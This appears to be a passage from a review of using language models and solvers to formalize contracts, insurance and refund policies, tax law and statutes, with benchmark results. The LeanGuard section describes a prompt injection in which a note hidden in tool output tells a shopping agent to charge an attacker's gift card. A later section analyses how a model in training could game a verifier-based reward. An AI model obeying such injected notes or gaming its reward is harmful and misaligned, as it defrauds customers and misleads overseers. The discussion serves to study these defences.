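Without guidance, translation made six of the seven models worse. Many programs did not run, so the researchers worked out by hand what the rules implied. Other programs ran but misrepresented the policy. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes joined the exclusions with "and" instead of "or", so a claimant lost the benefit only if, for instance, they were both a firefighter and at least 80 years old. Those rules would wrongly cover a 50-year-old firefighter burned in a fire, even though every step of the derivation would be valid. GPT-4o was erratic, with one of its ten attempts getting one question right and another getting eight.

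With guidance, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini answered all nine questions correctly in each of five attempts. DeepSeek-R1 lost points partly because one of its programs lacked a closing parenthesis. But the test had also become easier, because the questions were now written as Prolog code that used the expert's categories, so the models didn't have to decide how to represent the bite and the punch. The perfect scores show that the models could write the policy's rules in a given vocabulary, but not whether they could apply those rules to a claim described in English.

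Guidance was not enough for a more complicated policy. Kant and colleagues tested two kinds of fertility coverage in a Stanford student health plan, for which experts had already written a program. On these, o1 scored 95% and 87%, while the other three models scored between 37% and 72%.

A program can run without problems and still misstate the contract. The plan requires women aged 39 or older to have had a certain hormone test within the previous six months, and it applies a stricter standard to the results from age 40. GPT-4o's program included the stricter standard but left out the six-month limit. It would accept a test that a 39-year-old woman took a year ago, and checking each deduction would not reveal the missing rule. Comparing the program's answers with an expert's did reveal errors of this kind, which is possible when someone has prepared good test cases.

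### Writing the contract as code

The parties could avoid the problems of translation by writing the contract in a formal language from the start. Crafa and colleagues designed Stipula for this purpose. They point out that modern legal systems generally let people make contracts in any form they like, including a programming language.

A Stipula contract is always in one of several states, and the state determines what each party may do. One of their examples is a licence for software or an e-book. The customer pays in advance and tries the product. During the trial, this clause lets the customer buy it:

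```
@Trial Licensee : buy {
    balance ⊸ Licensor
    token ⊸ Licensee
} ⇒ @End
```

Only the licensee can use the purchase clause, and only in the state called Trial. When the licensee buys, the money goes to the licensor, the token that gives access to the product goes to the licensee, and the contract ends. If the trial runs out first, a timed event refunds the money and returns the token. In Stipula, a permission is therefore an action available in the current state, and an obligation is a deadline with an automatic consequence.

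Writing the code forces the parties to decide things that prose can leave vague. In the English version of the licence, a customer who doesn't buy gets back 90% of the price, because an "Authority" that supervises the contract keeps 10%. The English version doesn't specify who pays the Authority if the customer does buy. The code deducts the 10% at the start of the trial and later sends the rest to the licensor, so the licensor bears the cost. The parties may not have wanted that, but they can see it before they agree.

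It is also possible to prove how a formal contract behaves. In *Formal Verification of Legal Contracts*, Hähnle, Laneve and Veschetti (2025) translated Stipula contracts into annotated Java programs and checked them with the verification tool KeY, which automatically proved properties of a bet, a deposit, a loan and a licence. The main proof for each took between about 0.7 and 2.1 seconds. For the licence, KeY proved that exactly one party, or the contract itself, holds the token at any time. For the deposit contract, in which a farm stores flour and a client buys it, KeY proved that no flour appears or disappears and that the cycle of purchases and deliveries ends.

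These proofs work only for fairly simple contracts. The tool can't handle overlapping cycles, so the client has to wait for a new delivery after each purchase. The proof also assumes that every purchase in the cycle is the same size. The method can't yet handle contracts in which several clauses could apply at once or the timing is more complicated. Hähnle and colleagues generate the properties from the contract's code, so a proof shows that the program moves money and goods as written, but the parties still have to decide whether the code matches what they intended.

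Open texture is also still a problem. In Crafa and colleagues' licence, the customer must not publish the results of the trial, and the licensor must answer questions within ten hours. A program can't observe most of this, so the Authority decides whether someone has broken the rules and then triggers compensation. The code specifies where the money goes, but not what counts as publishing or as an answer. In a rental contract, an Authority would likewise have to judge whether the customer took proper care of the goods or used them only as intended. The version of the licence that Hähnle and colleagues verified has no Authority and omits the duties about publishing results and answering questions.

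The law can also override the code. Crafa and colleagues mention that the law may cancel an excessive interest rate or give consumers a right to withdraw from an online purchase that the contract doesn't include. They also require the parties to understand what the program will do, since otherwise there is no real agreement. Many people already accept online terms without reading them, and code might make this worse for anyone who can't program.

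Stipula also does little for contracts that exist only in prose. Koreeda and Manning cite an estimate that a typical Fortune 1000 company, one of the largest in America, has 20,000 to 40,000 active contracts. Moving these into a formal language would require the same kind of translation that made the NDAs and insurance policies difficult, with the same missing premises.

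## How well do automated checks of rule compliance work?

A company's refund policy is easier to formalize than a contract, because the company can decide how to read an unclear sentence and apply that reading to every customer, while neither party to a contract can settle its meaning alone. Several systems now check a model's answers or actions against such policies while a product is in use.

### From a written policy to a verdict

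Most of these systems work in four stages:

1. A language model translates the policy into formal rules, and people review them. This happens once.
2. For each case, a language model extracts the facts from the text, or a program reads them from a database.
3. A solver applies the rules to the facts.
4. The system returns a verdict and the rules behind it. If the answer doesn't follow from the rules, it returns a counterexample.

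Suppose a shop refunds items that customers return within 30 days of delivery, except sale items. R stands for "a refund is due", d for the number of days since delivery and S for "this was a sale item". The rule is R ↔ (d ≤ 30 and not S), where ↔ means "if and only if".

A customer writes that she ordered a lamp at full price on 1 March, received it on 9 March and returned it on 5 April. The correct value of d, the number of days from delivery to return, is 27. If the extraction model mistakes the order date for the delivery date, d becomes 35.

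| Facts extracted | Formulas sent to the solver | Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 27, not S | the rule, d = 27, not S, not R | unsat | A refund is due |
| d = 35, not S | the rule, d = 35, not S, R | unsat | No refund is due |

Both verdicts follow from their formulas, but the second one is wrong.

A mistake in the rules can affect every customer. If the translation had defined d as days since the order, for example, all customers would have less time to return an item. A reviewer could find that mistake by reading one line, before the first customer asks for a refund. Reviewing the rules would not catch the misread date, which affects only this customer. The explanation may help, because a customer who reads "returned 35 days after delivery" can object.

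The solver can also show that a fact is missing. If the customer hadn't mentioned the price, neither R nor "not R" would follow. The solver would find one situation in which the lamp was a sale item and another in which it wasn't, so the system could ask for the missing fact.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services sells a check of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, for chatbots. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) described the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, and An, Bayless and colleagues report newer results in a revised version with the same title.

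The system splits a policy document into passages, has a language model translate each into variables and rules, and merges the results. Experts can then read the rules in structured English, correct them and run test cases. This review is a lot of work for large documents. One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

An example from the paper shows what the solver contributes. A park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Visitors over 65 get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax applies to the final expense. Visitors may pay up to half the fee in credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value and come in blocks of five, but doing so caps their discount at 25%. A senior with $35.40 asks about a low-season visit, and the chatbot says the money is not enough.

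Without credits, the chatbot is right. The discounted fee is $22.50, the processing fee brings it to $32.50, and tax brings that to $35.75. With credits, the fee is $38.125. The visitor can cover $15 of it with credits that cost $9 and pay the other $23.125 in cash. The total after tax is about $35.34, just within the budget. The solver found this counterexample, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer.

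To check an answer, the system has to translate it into a premise P (a senior, low season, $35.40) and a conclusion C (no entry). A mistake here would be like the misread delivery date. So three language models translate the same text, and a solver compares the results by meaning instead of wording. The confidence in a pair of P and C is

confidence = (translations that entail P → C without contradicting P) / (all translations).

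If two models write "no entry" and the third writes "entry", the two versions receive confidences of 2/3 and 1/3. By default, the system requires 3/3 and otherwise reports that the translation is ambiguous. Comparing translations can't catch a misreading that all three models share, and the system does it only for the chatbot's answer, not for the policy.

If the translations agree, the solver tests the pair against the policy. "Valid" means C follows from P and the policy. "Invalid" means C contradicts them. "Satisfiable" means they neither prove nor rule out C, as in the park example. "Impossible" means P itself contradicts the policy.

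Formal rules can also improve answers without being used to check them. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) used Amazon's method to write accounting rules and put them in the model's prompt. Accuracy on financial questions rose by 4.3 points to 94.7%, though no solver tested the answers.

### What "99% soundness" measures

Amazon's researchers report soundness above 99%. They define soundness as

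soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved / all answers checked).

Soundness here differs from the sound-reasoning rate in the logic puzzles, which measured how many arguments were valid. A checker that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%.

An and colleagues tested the system on 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, using formal policies that nobody had reviewed. They made most of the wrong answers by changing right ones, for instance by removing a condition. They checked every pair three times, which gave 1,131 decisions about right answers and 558 about wrong ones.

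| Method | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Soundness | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| Amazon, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 7.3% |

The system did not certify 962 of the 1,131 right answers, or 85%. Requiring three matching translations removed 17 wrong approvals but also 148 right ones.

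About one in eighteen of the Amazon system's "valid" verdicts was wrong, which is the error rate a user who sees that verdict will mostly care about. The difference from Claude's 7.3% could be chance. The Amazon system had a clear advantage in approving only 1.8% of the wrong answers, compared with Claude's 8.8%. An and colleagues chose their measure because companies that run chatbots want to know how likely any given request is to get a wrong approval. They regard a refusal as a minor problem, since the chatbot can revise its answer or pass the question to a person.

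A third of the test answers were wrong, and a good chatbot would make fewer mistakes. If 90% of its answers were right and the checker's error rates stayed the same, only about 1.3% of approvals would be wrong.

Several hours of human review of Ryanair's refund policy raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and lowered the number of wrong answers approved from two to zero. These results are encouraging, but the test contained only 18 wrong answers, and the reviewers had used some of the test cases while revising the rules.

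The review also found an exception that the translation had missed. One rule denied a refund to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and another granted one to anyone denied boarding. A passenger denied boarding on such a flight fell under both, so the system reported "impossible" and listed the two rules. Other problems were in the policy itself. It offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether a passenger who took the delayed flight can claim it, so an expert has to decide.

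The chatbot can also use the solver's feedback to revise its answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of "valid" verdicts from 9% to 46%. But the same checker guided the revisions and gave the verdicts. In a similar experiment on the benchmark, the system approved 123 answers after up to ten rounds, and a panel of language models rejected about 53 of them. The panel also rejects many correct answers, so the true number of errors is probably lower.

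### Financial penalties in Taiwan

*Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (Hsia, Yu and Jiang, 2026) applied an SMT solver to 87 cases in which Taiwan's Financial Supervisory Commission had penalized a company. For each case, a language model found the laws that the decision cited, retrieved related provisions, and translated the law and the facts into formulas. The average case had about 13 variables and 31 constraints.

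The system then runs two tests. The first checks that the legal rules are satisfiable by themselves. The second checks that the rules, the facts and the statement "there is no penalty" are unsatisfiable together, because the company did break the law. If the second test returns "sat", the model revises its formulas until the test no longer does.

In one case, an insurer's own capital was 111.09% of its risk capital, an amount based on the risks it carries. The law sorts insurers into four levels by this ratio. The top level requires at least 200%, and level 3 covers ratios from 50% to below 150%. Level 3 insurers must submit and carry out an improvement plan, remove the people responsible and get approval for certain asset transactions. This insurer had submitted a plan but not carried it out, so the solver found a violation.

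Manual review found the model's first version of the code correct in 75 of the 87 cases (86.2%). The researchers had the model revise the other 12. Since every case was a known violation, the figure doesn't show how often the system would flag a company that had followed the rules. The second test also relies on knowing the outcome, so it can't guide the translation of a new case.

Hsia and colleagues also used Z3 to find the smallest change that would have made a company compliant. The solver must keep every legal rule satisfied but can change the facts of the case, and it changes as few as possible. For the insurer, it changed one fact, from "plan not carried out" to "plan carried out".

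That advice depends on the insurer having met the other two level 3 requirements. The case description didn't say whether it had, so the solver was free to assume that it had. The published formulas also allow another solution with a single change, raising the insurer's capital from 111.09 to 200. The search considers only how many facts change and ignores how hard they would be to change.

The paper reports 100% accuracy for these corrections and 33.3% for a language model alone. But the solver's own output served as the answer key, so a perfect score was almost guaranteed. The model's score is more informative, as the model answered that there was no solution in 50 of the 63 cases that had one. The solver needed about 0.004 seconds per correction, compared with 1.47 seconds for the model, but its formulas had to be written first, which took about 37 seconds per case.

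### Checking what an agent does

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command that changes a customer's order. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, placed a check written in Lean between the agent and its tools. The agent proposes a tool call, and the call runs only if the policy allows it:

allow ↔ at least one permit applies, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies and no error occurs.

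Rules can refer to earlier events. For example, an agent may have to look up an order before changing it. If a fact is missing, the evaluation fails and the system blocks the call.

LeanGuard's developers proved once that the program which evaluates the rules returns "allow" exactly when the call and the recorded history satisfy the policy. Lean checks that proof when the developer builds the policy, and the program then runs without constructing a new proof for each call.

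In one example, a customer wants to exchange an item. A note hidden in a tool's output tells the agent to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card and claims that the customer has agreed. LeanGuard uses only its own log and the shop's database as evidence, so it ignores the note. It blocks the call because the card isn't on the customer's account and the log contains no confirmation.

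The facts therefore come mostly from a database instead of a model's reading of a message, which avoids many extraction errors. The guarantee still takes four things as given:

- The Lean policy matches the written one. A language model drafted the 45 rules for customer service in retail, airlines and telecoms, and people corrected them. They cover only the parts of the written policies that a check on tool calls can enforce.
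- The program that reads the database reports its contents correctly.
- Every tool call that matters goes through the check.
- The records of customers' consent are correct. In the experiments, another language model played the part of the confirmation screen, and it made some mistakes.

Sankar and colleagues tested five models with up to 27 billion parameters on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. Without the check, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, in 28 of about 1,390 conversations. With it they made none, as the proof implies. The share of tasks completed fell from 72.7% without the check to 68.9% when blocked agents were told only that their call had not run, and to 70.9% when they were also told which rule they had broken. The smaller drop could be due to chance.

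On DTap, a test with deliberate attacks, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of malicious instructions in the user's own request from 57.9% to 5.9%. It also reduced success on ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the agents had permission to read data but not to change it. In telecoms, where ordinary tasks rarely require changing data, success on those tasks stayed at about 75% while attack success fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. LeanGuard checks only tool calls, so attacks that do harm through the agent's words still worked.

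A formal policy can easily be too strict. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) automatically translated an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of those rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of ordinary tasks that had passed the hand-coded rules. The agent tried to change a record in 86 of these runs, and the new policy blocked 85 of them. Two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before any change. The study measured how much of the policy the rules covered, but it did not test whether an agent could still do its job under them.

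### Is a solver better than a model that reads the policy?

In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 translate each policy into a logic program once. Smaller models then extracted the facts of each case, without seeing the policy, and a solver worked out the answer. For comparison, the smaller models also read the policy and answered directly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the largest and smallest of these models. The figures for the direct method come from the better of two prompts.

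| Task | GPT-OSS-120B, direct | GPT-OSS-120B with solver | Granite 8B, direct | Granite 8B with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 38 | 100 | 1 | 61 |
| Income tax | 10 | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Basketball transfers and salary rules | 25 | 48 | 32 | 36 |
| Workplace conduct | 95 | 96 | 96 | 93 |

On baggage fees, Granite's main problem was recording the facts incorrectly. It recorded a flight from Wuhan to Portland as domestic, so the solver, though it worked correctly, applied the wrong fees and arrived at $2,249 instead of $2,314. GPT-OSS made no such mistakes with the same rules.

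On income tax, most of the errors seem to come from how the rules were encoded. All four models in the study used the same logic program and scored exactly 31% with the solver, and their scores matched at each of the three levels of difficulty. If bad extraction had caused most of the errors, the larger models should have done better. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their programs have gaps.

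However, the direct method was a weak baseline because its responses averaged 63 tokens on baggage fees and 28 on taxes, too short to write out a long calculation.

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested stronger models on 100 tax cases from SARA, the collection that VeriCoT also used. SARA's tax law was edited to remove ambiguities, and its hand-written Prolog translations of the law and cases solve every case. Any failure therefore comes from the model. The model either calculated the tax directly or translated the law and the facts into a Prolog program. In the "twice" rows, the system answered only if two attempts agreed.

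| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Direct | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3 | Direct, twice | 41 | 17 | 42 |
| o3 | Prolog | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| o3 | Prolog, twice | 65 | 9 | 26 |
| GPT-5 | Direct | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | Direct, twice | 73 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | Prolog | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | Prolog, twice | 31 | 5 | 64 |

Prolog was clearly better for o3. For GPT-5, asking twice in English gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than a single Prolog program.

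The size of the errors matters too. Jurayj and colleagues estimated the cost per case by counting any overpaid tax, a 20% penalty on serious underpayment, and $270, the average American's filing cost, for each case without an answer. For o3, Prolog reduced the cost from $6,432 to $47. For GPT-5, the cost was $123 with Prolog and $219 with two direct answers, even though the direct answers were wrong less often. The margin of error on the $219 is larger than $219 because a few large mistakes account for most of the cost.

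Results are similarly mixed on *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 6,232 questions about taxes, baggage fees, immigration and housing law. On its hard baggage cases, o3 scored 37.8% when it answered directly, 18.5% when it wrote Prolog without worked examples, and 90.8% when it wrote Prolog after seeing some. As with the expert's list of facts for the insurance policy, much of the gain came from showing the model how to represent a case. On yes-or-no tax questions, most models did better without Prolog.

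Dou and colleagues also classified the errors in cases that three OpenAI models got wrong on every attempt. In housing law, over 93% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In tax calculations, 42% to 52% came from encoding the wrong facts, such as a person's filing status, and about a third came from applying the wrong rule. So reviewing the rules in advance would help much more with housing than with taxes.

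A strong model can also do better just by reading more carefully. In *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), the model could search the law in a file, instead of receiving the whole text at once, and run calculations in Python. On the 35 hard tax cases in DeonticBench, GPT-5.2 rose from 30% to 60%. Its best score with Prolog in the earlier study was 27.6%. Weaker models struggled, and Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11%.

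None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably be better at both reading a policy and translating it into formal rules. Even a more accurate model that only reads the policy would leave an auditor with no formal rules to inspect, so accuracy is not the only consideration in choosing between the two methods.

### Which rules suit a solver?

Automated checks are well suited to rules about thresholds, dates and permissions, because these depend on a number, a date or a database entry that two people looking it up will usually agree on. Words like "reasonable" and "appropriate" have no fixed boundaries, so someone has to judge whether they apply before the solver can check the rule.

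| Rule | Fact the solver needs | Who or what can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Return the item within 30 days of delivery | Two dates | The shop's database |
| Only the account holder may change an order | The identity of the person asking | The login system |
| The customer must approve the charge | A record of approval | A confirmation screen |
| Staff must respond within a reasonable time | Whether the time was reasonable | A person's or a model's judgment |

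The workplace rules in the study by Nair and colleagues are an example of the last kind of case. The rules were as simple as a ban on working under the influence of drugs, so the solver had almost nothing to deduce and didn't improve the results. The hard part was understanding the messages. One message was a reminder that using vape pens before meetings violates company policy. Granite classified the reminder itself as a violation because it mentioned substances.

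Breaking a policy into parts can still help when the policy depends on such judgments. In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) turn a policy into narrow questions for a small language model and use ordinary code to count, compare and combine the answers. They report that the verdicts are more stable than those of large reasoning models that judge the whole policy at once, and a reviewer can see which answers led to each verdict. But the method loses the formal guarantee because a model still answers each question.

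## Can laws and policies supply the training reward?

Most of the systems in the last section checked answers or actions while a product was in use, so a failed check didn't change the model. In *Closing the Loop*, Armin Heydari of Harvard University and Torben Leowald of Columbia Law School propose using such checks in training. A language model would translate statutes into code, a program would check the code, and the results would determine the reward. Heydari and Leowald hope this will do for legal models what Lean has done for mathematical ones. They have not built or benchmarked the system. Other researchers have trained models in a similar way, but on much narrower rules about who may do what in a computer system.

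### From a statute to a reward

The proposal's formal language extends Catala, a programming language for statutes, with obligations, permissions, prohibitions and more precise date calculations. After a language model translates a provision into this language, a small program called the kernel checks the code without using a language model. It tests whether each operation receives the right kind of object and whether every input leads to a single result. It also uses the Z3 solver to test general conditions, for example that nobody owes a negative amount of tax.

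The results become a reward for GRPO. Code earns full marks if it passes the type check and a suite of tests, which come from legal commentaries and worked examples. It earns partial credit if it passes the type check but fails the tests, and nothing if it fails the type check. Heydari and Leowald also outline a finer version, with weights that they offer only as an illustration:

| Check | Weight |
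|---|---|
| The types fit | 0.1 |
| The code has no conflicts or undefined results | 0.2 |
| The code passes its tests | 0.4 |
| The solver confirms the general conditions | 0.2 |
| The code follows the statute's structure of rules and exceptions | 0.1 |

Another score would come from translating the code back into ordinary language and comparing the translation with the statute. When the model's attempts at a provision have mixed results, lawyers would correct them, and the corrections would become new training examples and tests.

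### Exceptions, conflicts and gaps

Statutes usually give a general rule first and the exceptions later. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, describe a language built around this pattern. Their main example is section 121 of the US tax code, which lets people who sell their home keep part of the profit tax-free. The limit is $250,000, or $500,000 for certain married couples. In simplified form, the code is:

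```
definition gain_cap equals $250,000

exception definition gain_cap
  under condition paragraph_A_applies
  consequence equals $500,000
```

Catala looks at the exceptions first and turns to the general rule only if none applies. There are three possible results, namely a value, a conflict or a gap:

| Exceptions that apply | Does the general rule's condition hold? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One | Makes no difference | The exception's value |
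| None | Yes | The general rule's value |
| Two or more | Makes no difference | Conflict |
| None | No | Gap |

Without the word `exception`, the two definitions above would have equal rank. Both would apply to a couple who qualify for the higher limit, and the program would stop with a conflict. If the statute had a limit only for single people, a couple's tax return would produce a gap.

Heydari and Leowald interpret a conflict as an ambiguity in the statute and a gap as a case that the statute doesn't cover. But Merigoux and colleagues point out that a conflict can also come from a programmer's error. In training, the model writes the program, and it may have missed an "unless" in the statute. If two provisions really contradict each other, however, a faithful translation contains a conflict and loses reward. A model could earn that reward by inventing a rule that one provision overrides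 the other.

Writing Catala code also forces people to settle questions that a statute leaves implicit. To qualify under section 121, sellers must have owned the home and lived in it for two years. The 2021 version of Catala had no built-in year, so the programmers wrote 730 days, following a tax regulation.

This kind of close reading can find mistakes. Merigoux and colleagues wrote the rules for French family benefits in Catala and compared their code with OpenFisca, the open-source project behind a government benefits simulator. OpenFisca wrongly applied an income limit to families with one child in overseas territories. The original paper reports this bug only in OpenFisca, although *Closing the Loop* places it in the benefits agency's production software.

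The work is slow, however. Four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers covered about 15% of section 121. As evidence that a language model could take over, Heydari and Leowald cite *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025), in which GPT-4.1 translated 89 provisions of French tax and benefits law. With 16 similar examples in the prompt, 88.8% of the translations were syntactically valid Catala, compared with 2.2% with no examples. The prompt also included human-written code declaring the legal concepts and data types.

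Lorenzo and colleagues measured how closely each translation resembled the human version, but they did not run the translations on test cases, and valid code can still get the law wrong. In one housing benefit rule, a model's code applied an amount until the end of 2023, while the human version stopped at the end of September. Another translation left out an exception that the French text stated explicitly. The researchers think the code could save lawyers and programmers some work, but they do not claim it is usable as it is. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so current models would probably do better.

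Heydari and Leowald also cite the 99% soundness that Amazon's researchers reported, but that figure does not measure how often a translation is correct.

### A German deadline

Deadlines seem like an ideal case for this method, and mistakes with them are costly. Missed deadlines account for 28% of malpractice claims, according to a 2019 newsletter for Oregon lawyers cited by Heydari and Leowald.

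Their example is the calculation of time limits in German law. Suppose someone has one month to appeal against a judgment that they received on 31 January 2027. The relevant rules are in the German Civil Code's *Division 4. Periods of time and fixed dates*:

1. If an event starts the period, the day of the event does not count (section 187(1)).
2. A period of one month then ends on the day of the next month that has the same number as the day of the event (section 188(2)). Here that would be 31 February.
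3. If there is no such day, the period ends on the last day of the month (section 188(3)). That is 28 February, a Sunday.
4. If the last day is a Saturday, Sunday or public holiday, the next working day takes its place (section 193). The deadline is therefore Monday, 1 March.

Section 193 covers only declarations of intent and acts of performance, so the last step does not apply to every period. That step does apply to time limits in civil court proceedings, according to the European Judicial Network's *Time limits on procedures*. The end date can also depend on the place. A period that would otherwise end on 8 March runs a day longer in Berlin, where that day is a public holiday, than in Bavaria.

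The third step requires a program to round an impossible date down instead of up. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) describes how Catala programmers can now specify the rounding direction. The compiler can also test whether the direction could affect the result.

*Closing the Loop* gets the second step wrong for periods that start with an event. Its summary of section 188(2) ends the period on the day that corresponds to the day before the trigger. That is the rule for periods that start at the beginning of a day, such as a one-month rental from 1 March, which ends on 31 March. A period that starts with an event ends on the day that corresponds to the day of the event, as *Computation of Time Limits* in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law confirms. Someone who received a judgment on 14 April 2027 would have until 14 May to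 appeal, but the summary's rule would end the period on 13 May.

### Can a model game the reward?

Heydari and Leowald call their reward "non-gameable in the relevant sense" because it can't reward code that the verifier does not certify. But a verifier can certify only what its conditions express. For the deadline, they name two conditions that the kernel would prove for all inputs:

- The deadline is not earlier than the trigger.
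- The deadline is not earlier than the raw deadline, which is the date before any shift for weekends and holidays.

A program that adds two months instead of one satisfies both, and so do programs with smaller mistakes. The table shows the deadlines that four programs would calculate for a one-month period in 2027.

| Program | Trigger on 31 January | Trigger on 31 March | Trigger on 14 April |
|---|---|---|---|
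| Correct | 1 March | 30 April | 14 May |
| Uses the rule in the paper's summary | 1 March | 30 April | 13 May |
| Rounds impossible dates up | 1 March | 3 May | 14 May |
| Adds two months | 31 March | 31 May | 14 June |

The original example, 31 January, exposes only the two-month mistake. It misses the rounding mistake because rounding 31 February up gives 1 March, and the weekend rule moves the correct deadline to the same day. Testing both of the other dates distinguishes all four programs, but testing only one of them does not, so the reward depends heavily on which tests someone has written. Heydari and Leowald add that the kernel verifies "that the calculations are correct", but the solver could do this only if someone supplied a formula for the correct date.

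Stronger conditions would help. For example, the kernel could require the raw deadline of a one-month period to fall between 28 and 31 days after the trigger. The two-month program would then fail. The program based on the paper's summary would also fail, because it would end a period that started on 15 February 2027 after only 27 days. The program that rounds up would still pass.

Under the illustrative weights, the two-month program would receive a reward of 0.6 even if it failed every test. If all the other attempts in its group received zero, GRPO would reinforce it as strongly as it would a correct program. In the full version of the proposal, whether a program passes the kernel determines whether its reward is positive or negative, and the other scores affect only the size of the reward. That would not solve the problem, because the two-month program passes the kernel and would still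 receive a positive reward.

Comparing a back-translation with the statute would probably reveal that "one month" had become "two months". But this comparison relies on a language model or a similar judge, and Heydari and Leowald warn that a model in training can learn to satisfy that judge instead of meeting the actual standard.

They acknowledge that the code may encode the wrong rule and suggest three remedies. The first and most useful is to test the code against worked examples from legal commentaries, though the table shows that the choice of examples matters. The second is to generate hundreds of thousands of inputs automatically so that the tests reach every branch of the code. This can uncover conflicts and gaps, but detecting a wrong date also requires knowing the right date for each input.

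The third remedy is to print each paragraph of the statute next to its code so that lawyers can compare them. Merigoux and colleagues tried this with 18 law students who had never programmed. They planted a bug by reversing a comparison, so that "at most" became "at least" or the other way round. After 10 minutes of reading and 15 minutes of questions and answers, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required. Only two of the seven had spotted the bug, so five approved faulty code. Merigoux and colleagues still found the result very encouraging after such a short introduction, and experienced tax lawyers might do better.

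Heydari and Leowald argue that the remaining risk is still smaller than with an unverified model, which can both misread the rule and misapply it. This assumes that translating a rule into code adds no misreadings. In Kant and colleagues' insurance experiments, which the paper cites, unguided translation often did worse than answering directly.

### Five factors, any assessment

For law with open texture, the proposal promises less. The kernel would check that an analysis has the right structure but not that its judgments are right. The example is the Commerce Clause of the US Constitution, which gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Congress may regulate the channels of that commerce, the people and things involved in it, and activities that substantially affect it. For the last group, Heydari and Leowald list five factors from the Supreme Court's 1995 decision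 in *United States v. Lopez*:

- Is the activity economic in nature?
- Does the law require a connection to movement between states?
- Did Congress record findings about the effect on commerce?
- Is the link between the activity and commerce too weak?
- Does the law concern matters traditionally left to the states?

In the code, each factor has a written justification and one of three values: "supports", "opposes" or "neutral". The kernel checks that all five factors have a value, are in the right order and fit together.

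If people grow marijuana for their own medical use, one analysis might mark the activity as economic because marijuana has a large market, while another might mark it as not economic because nobody sells anything. The kernel would accept both if the other values fitted, so both could earn the full reward for structure. It can require the justification field to contain text, but it cannot check whether the text gives a good reason.

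Even the rules about structure can involve a disputed reading of the law. Under one of the kernel's rules, a law fails if the activity it regulates is not economic, regardless of the remaining factors. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), which the paper also cites, the Supreme Court noted that it had upheld such laws only for economic activity, but it declined to adopt a categorical rule. A reward based on the kernel's rule would teach a model to treat the question as settled.

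Heydari and Leowald also want the kernel to verify that an analysis faithfully reports the reasoning of the precedents it cites. A program can look up whether a case exists, but judging whether a summary is faithful to the case's reasoning requires interpretation. They leave the necessary extension of the kernel to future work.

### Does precedent close the open questions?

The main objection to the proposal is that most difficult legal questions depend on open terms, so the kernel could handle only the easy ones. Heydari and Leowald reply that precedent steadily reduces the number of open questions. For example, the Supreme Court held in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) that growing marijuana for personal medical use was economic activity. Lower courts must now follow that decision, so a kernel could check this factor in similar cases.

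They base the general argument on the philosopher John Horty's account of precedent, in which each decision ranks the reasons on the two sides. Suppose a court applies the ban on vehicles in the park to a moped. It decides that the danger from a fast motor vehicle outweighs the fact that people ride mopeds for fun. That ranking has consequences for later cases:

| New case | Reasons present | Is it a vehicle? |
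|---|---|---|
| Motorized scooter | Dangerous speed, recreation | The court must say yes |
| Child's tricycle | Recreation only | The court must say no |
| Ambulance | Emergency use, which no court has weighed | The court may decide either way |

If a court later rules on ambulances, the ranking grows and fewer cases remain open. The account explains well how one ruling can settle many cases without anyone defining "vehicle", but it doesn't establish that the open part of the law will keep shrinking.

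One difficulty, as the ambulance shows, is that each decision settles questions about reasons courts have already considered, while new technology and new ways of life bring new reasons. A delivery robot, for instance, is slow and motorized, and nobody rides it for fun. The number of open cases will fall only if courts settle them faster than new ones appear, and Heydari and Leowald offer no data on this.

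Someone also has to decide what the earlier case stood for. If the moped ruling was about speed, it doesn't apply to a slow electric wheelchair, but if it was about motors, it might. "Dangerous speed" is also open to interpretation. Heydari and Leowald concede that their reply works only if the formal versions of the law and the facts are detailed enough. They expect that more precedent and better technology will eventually provide that detail.

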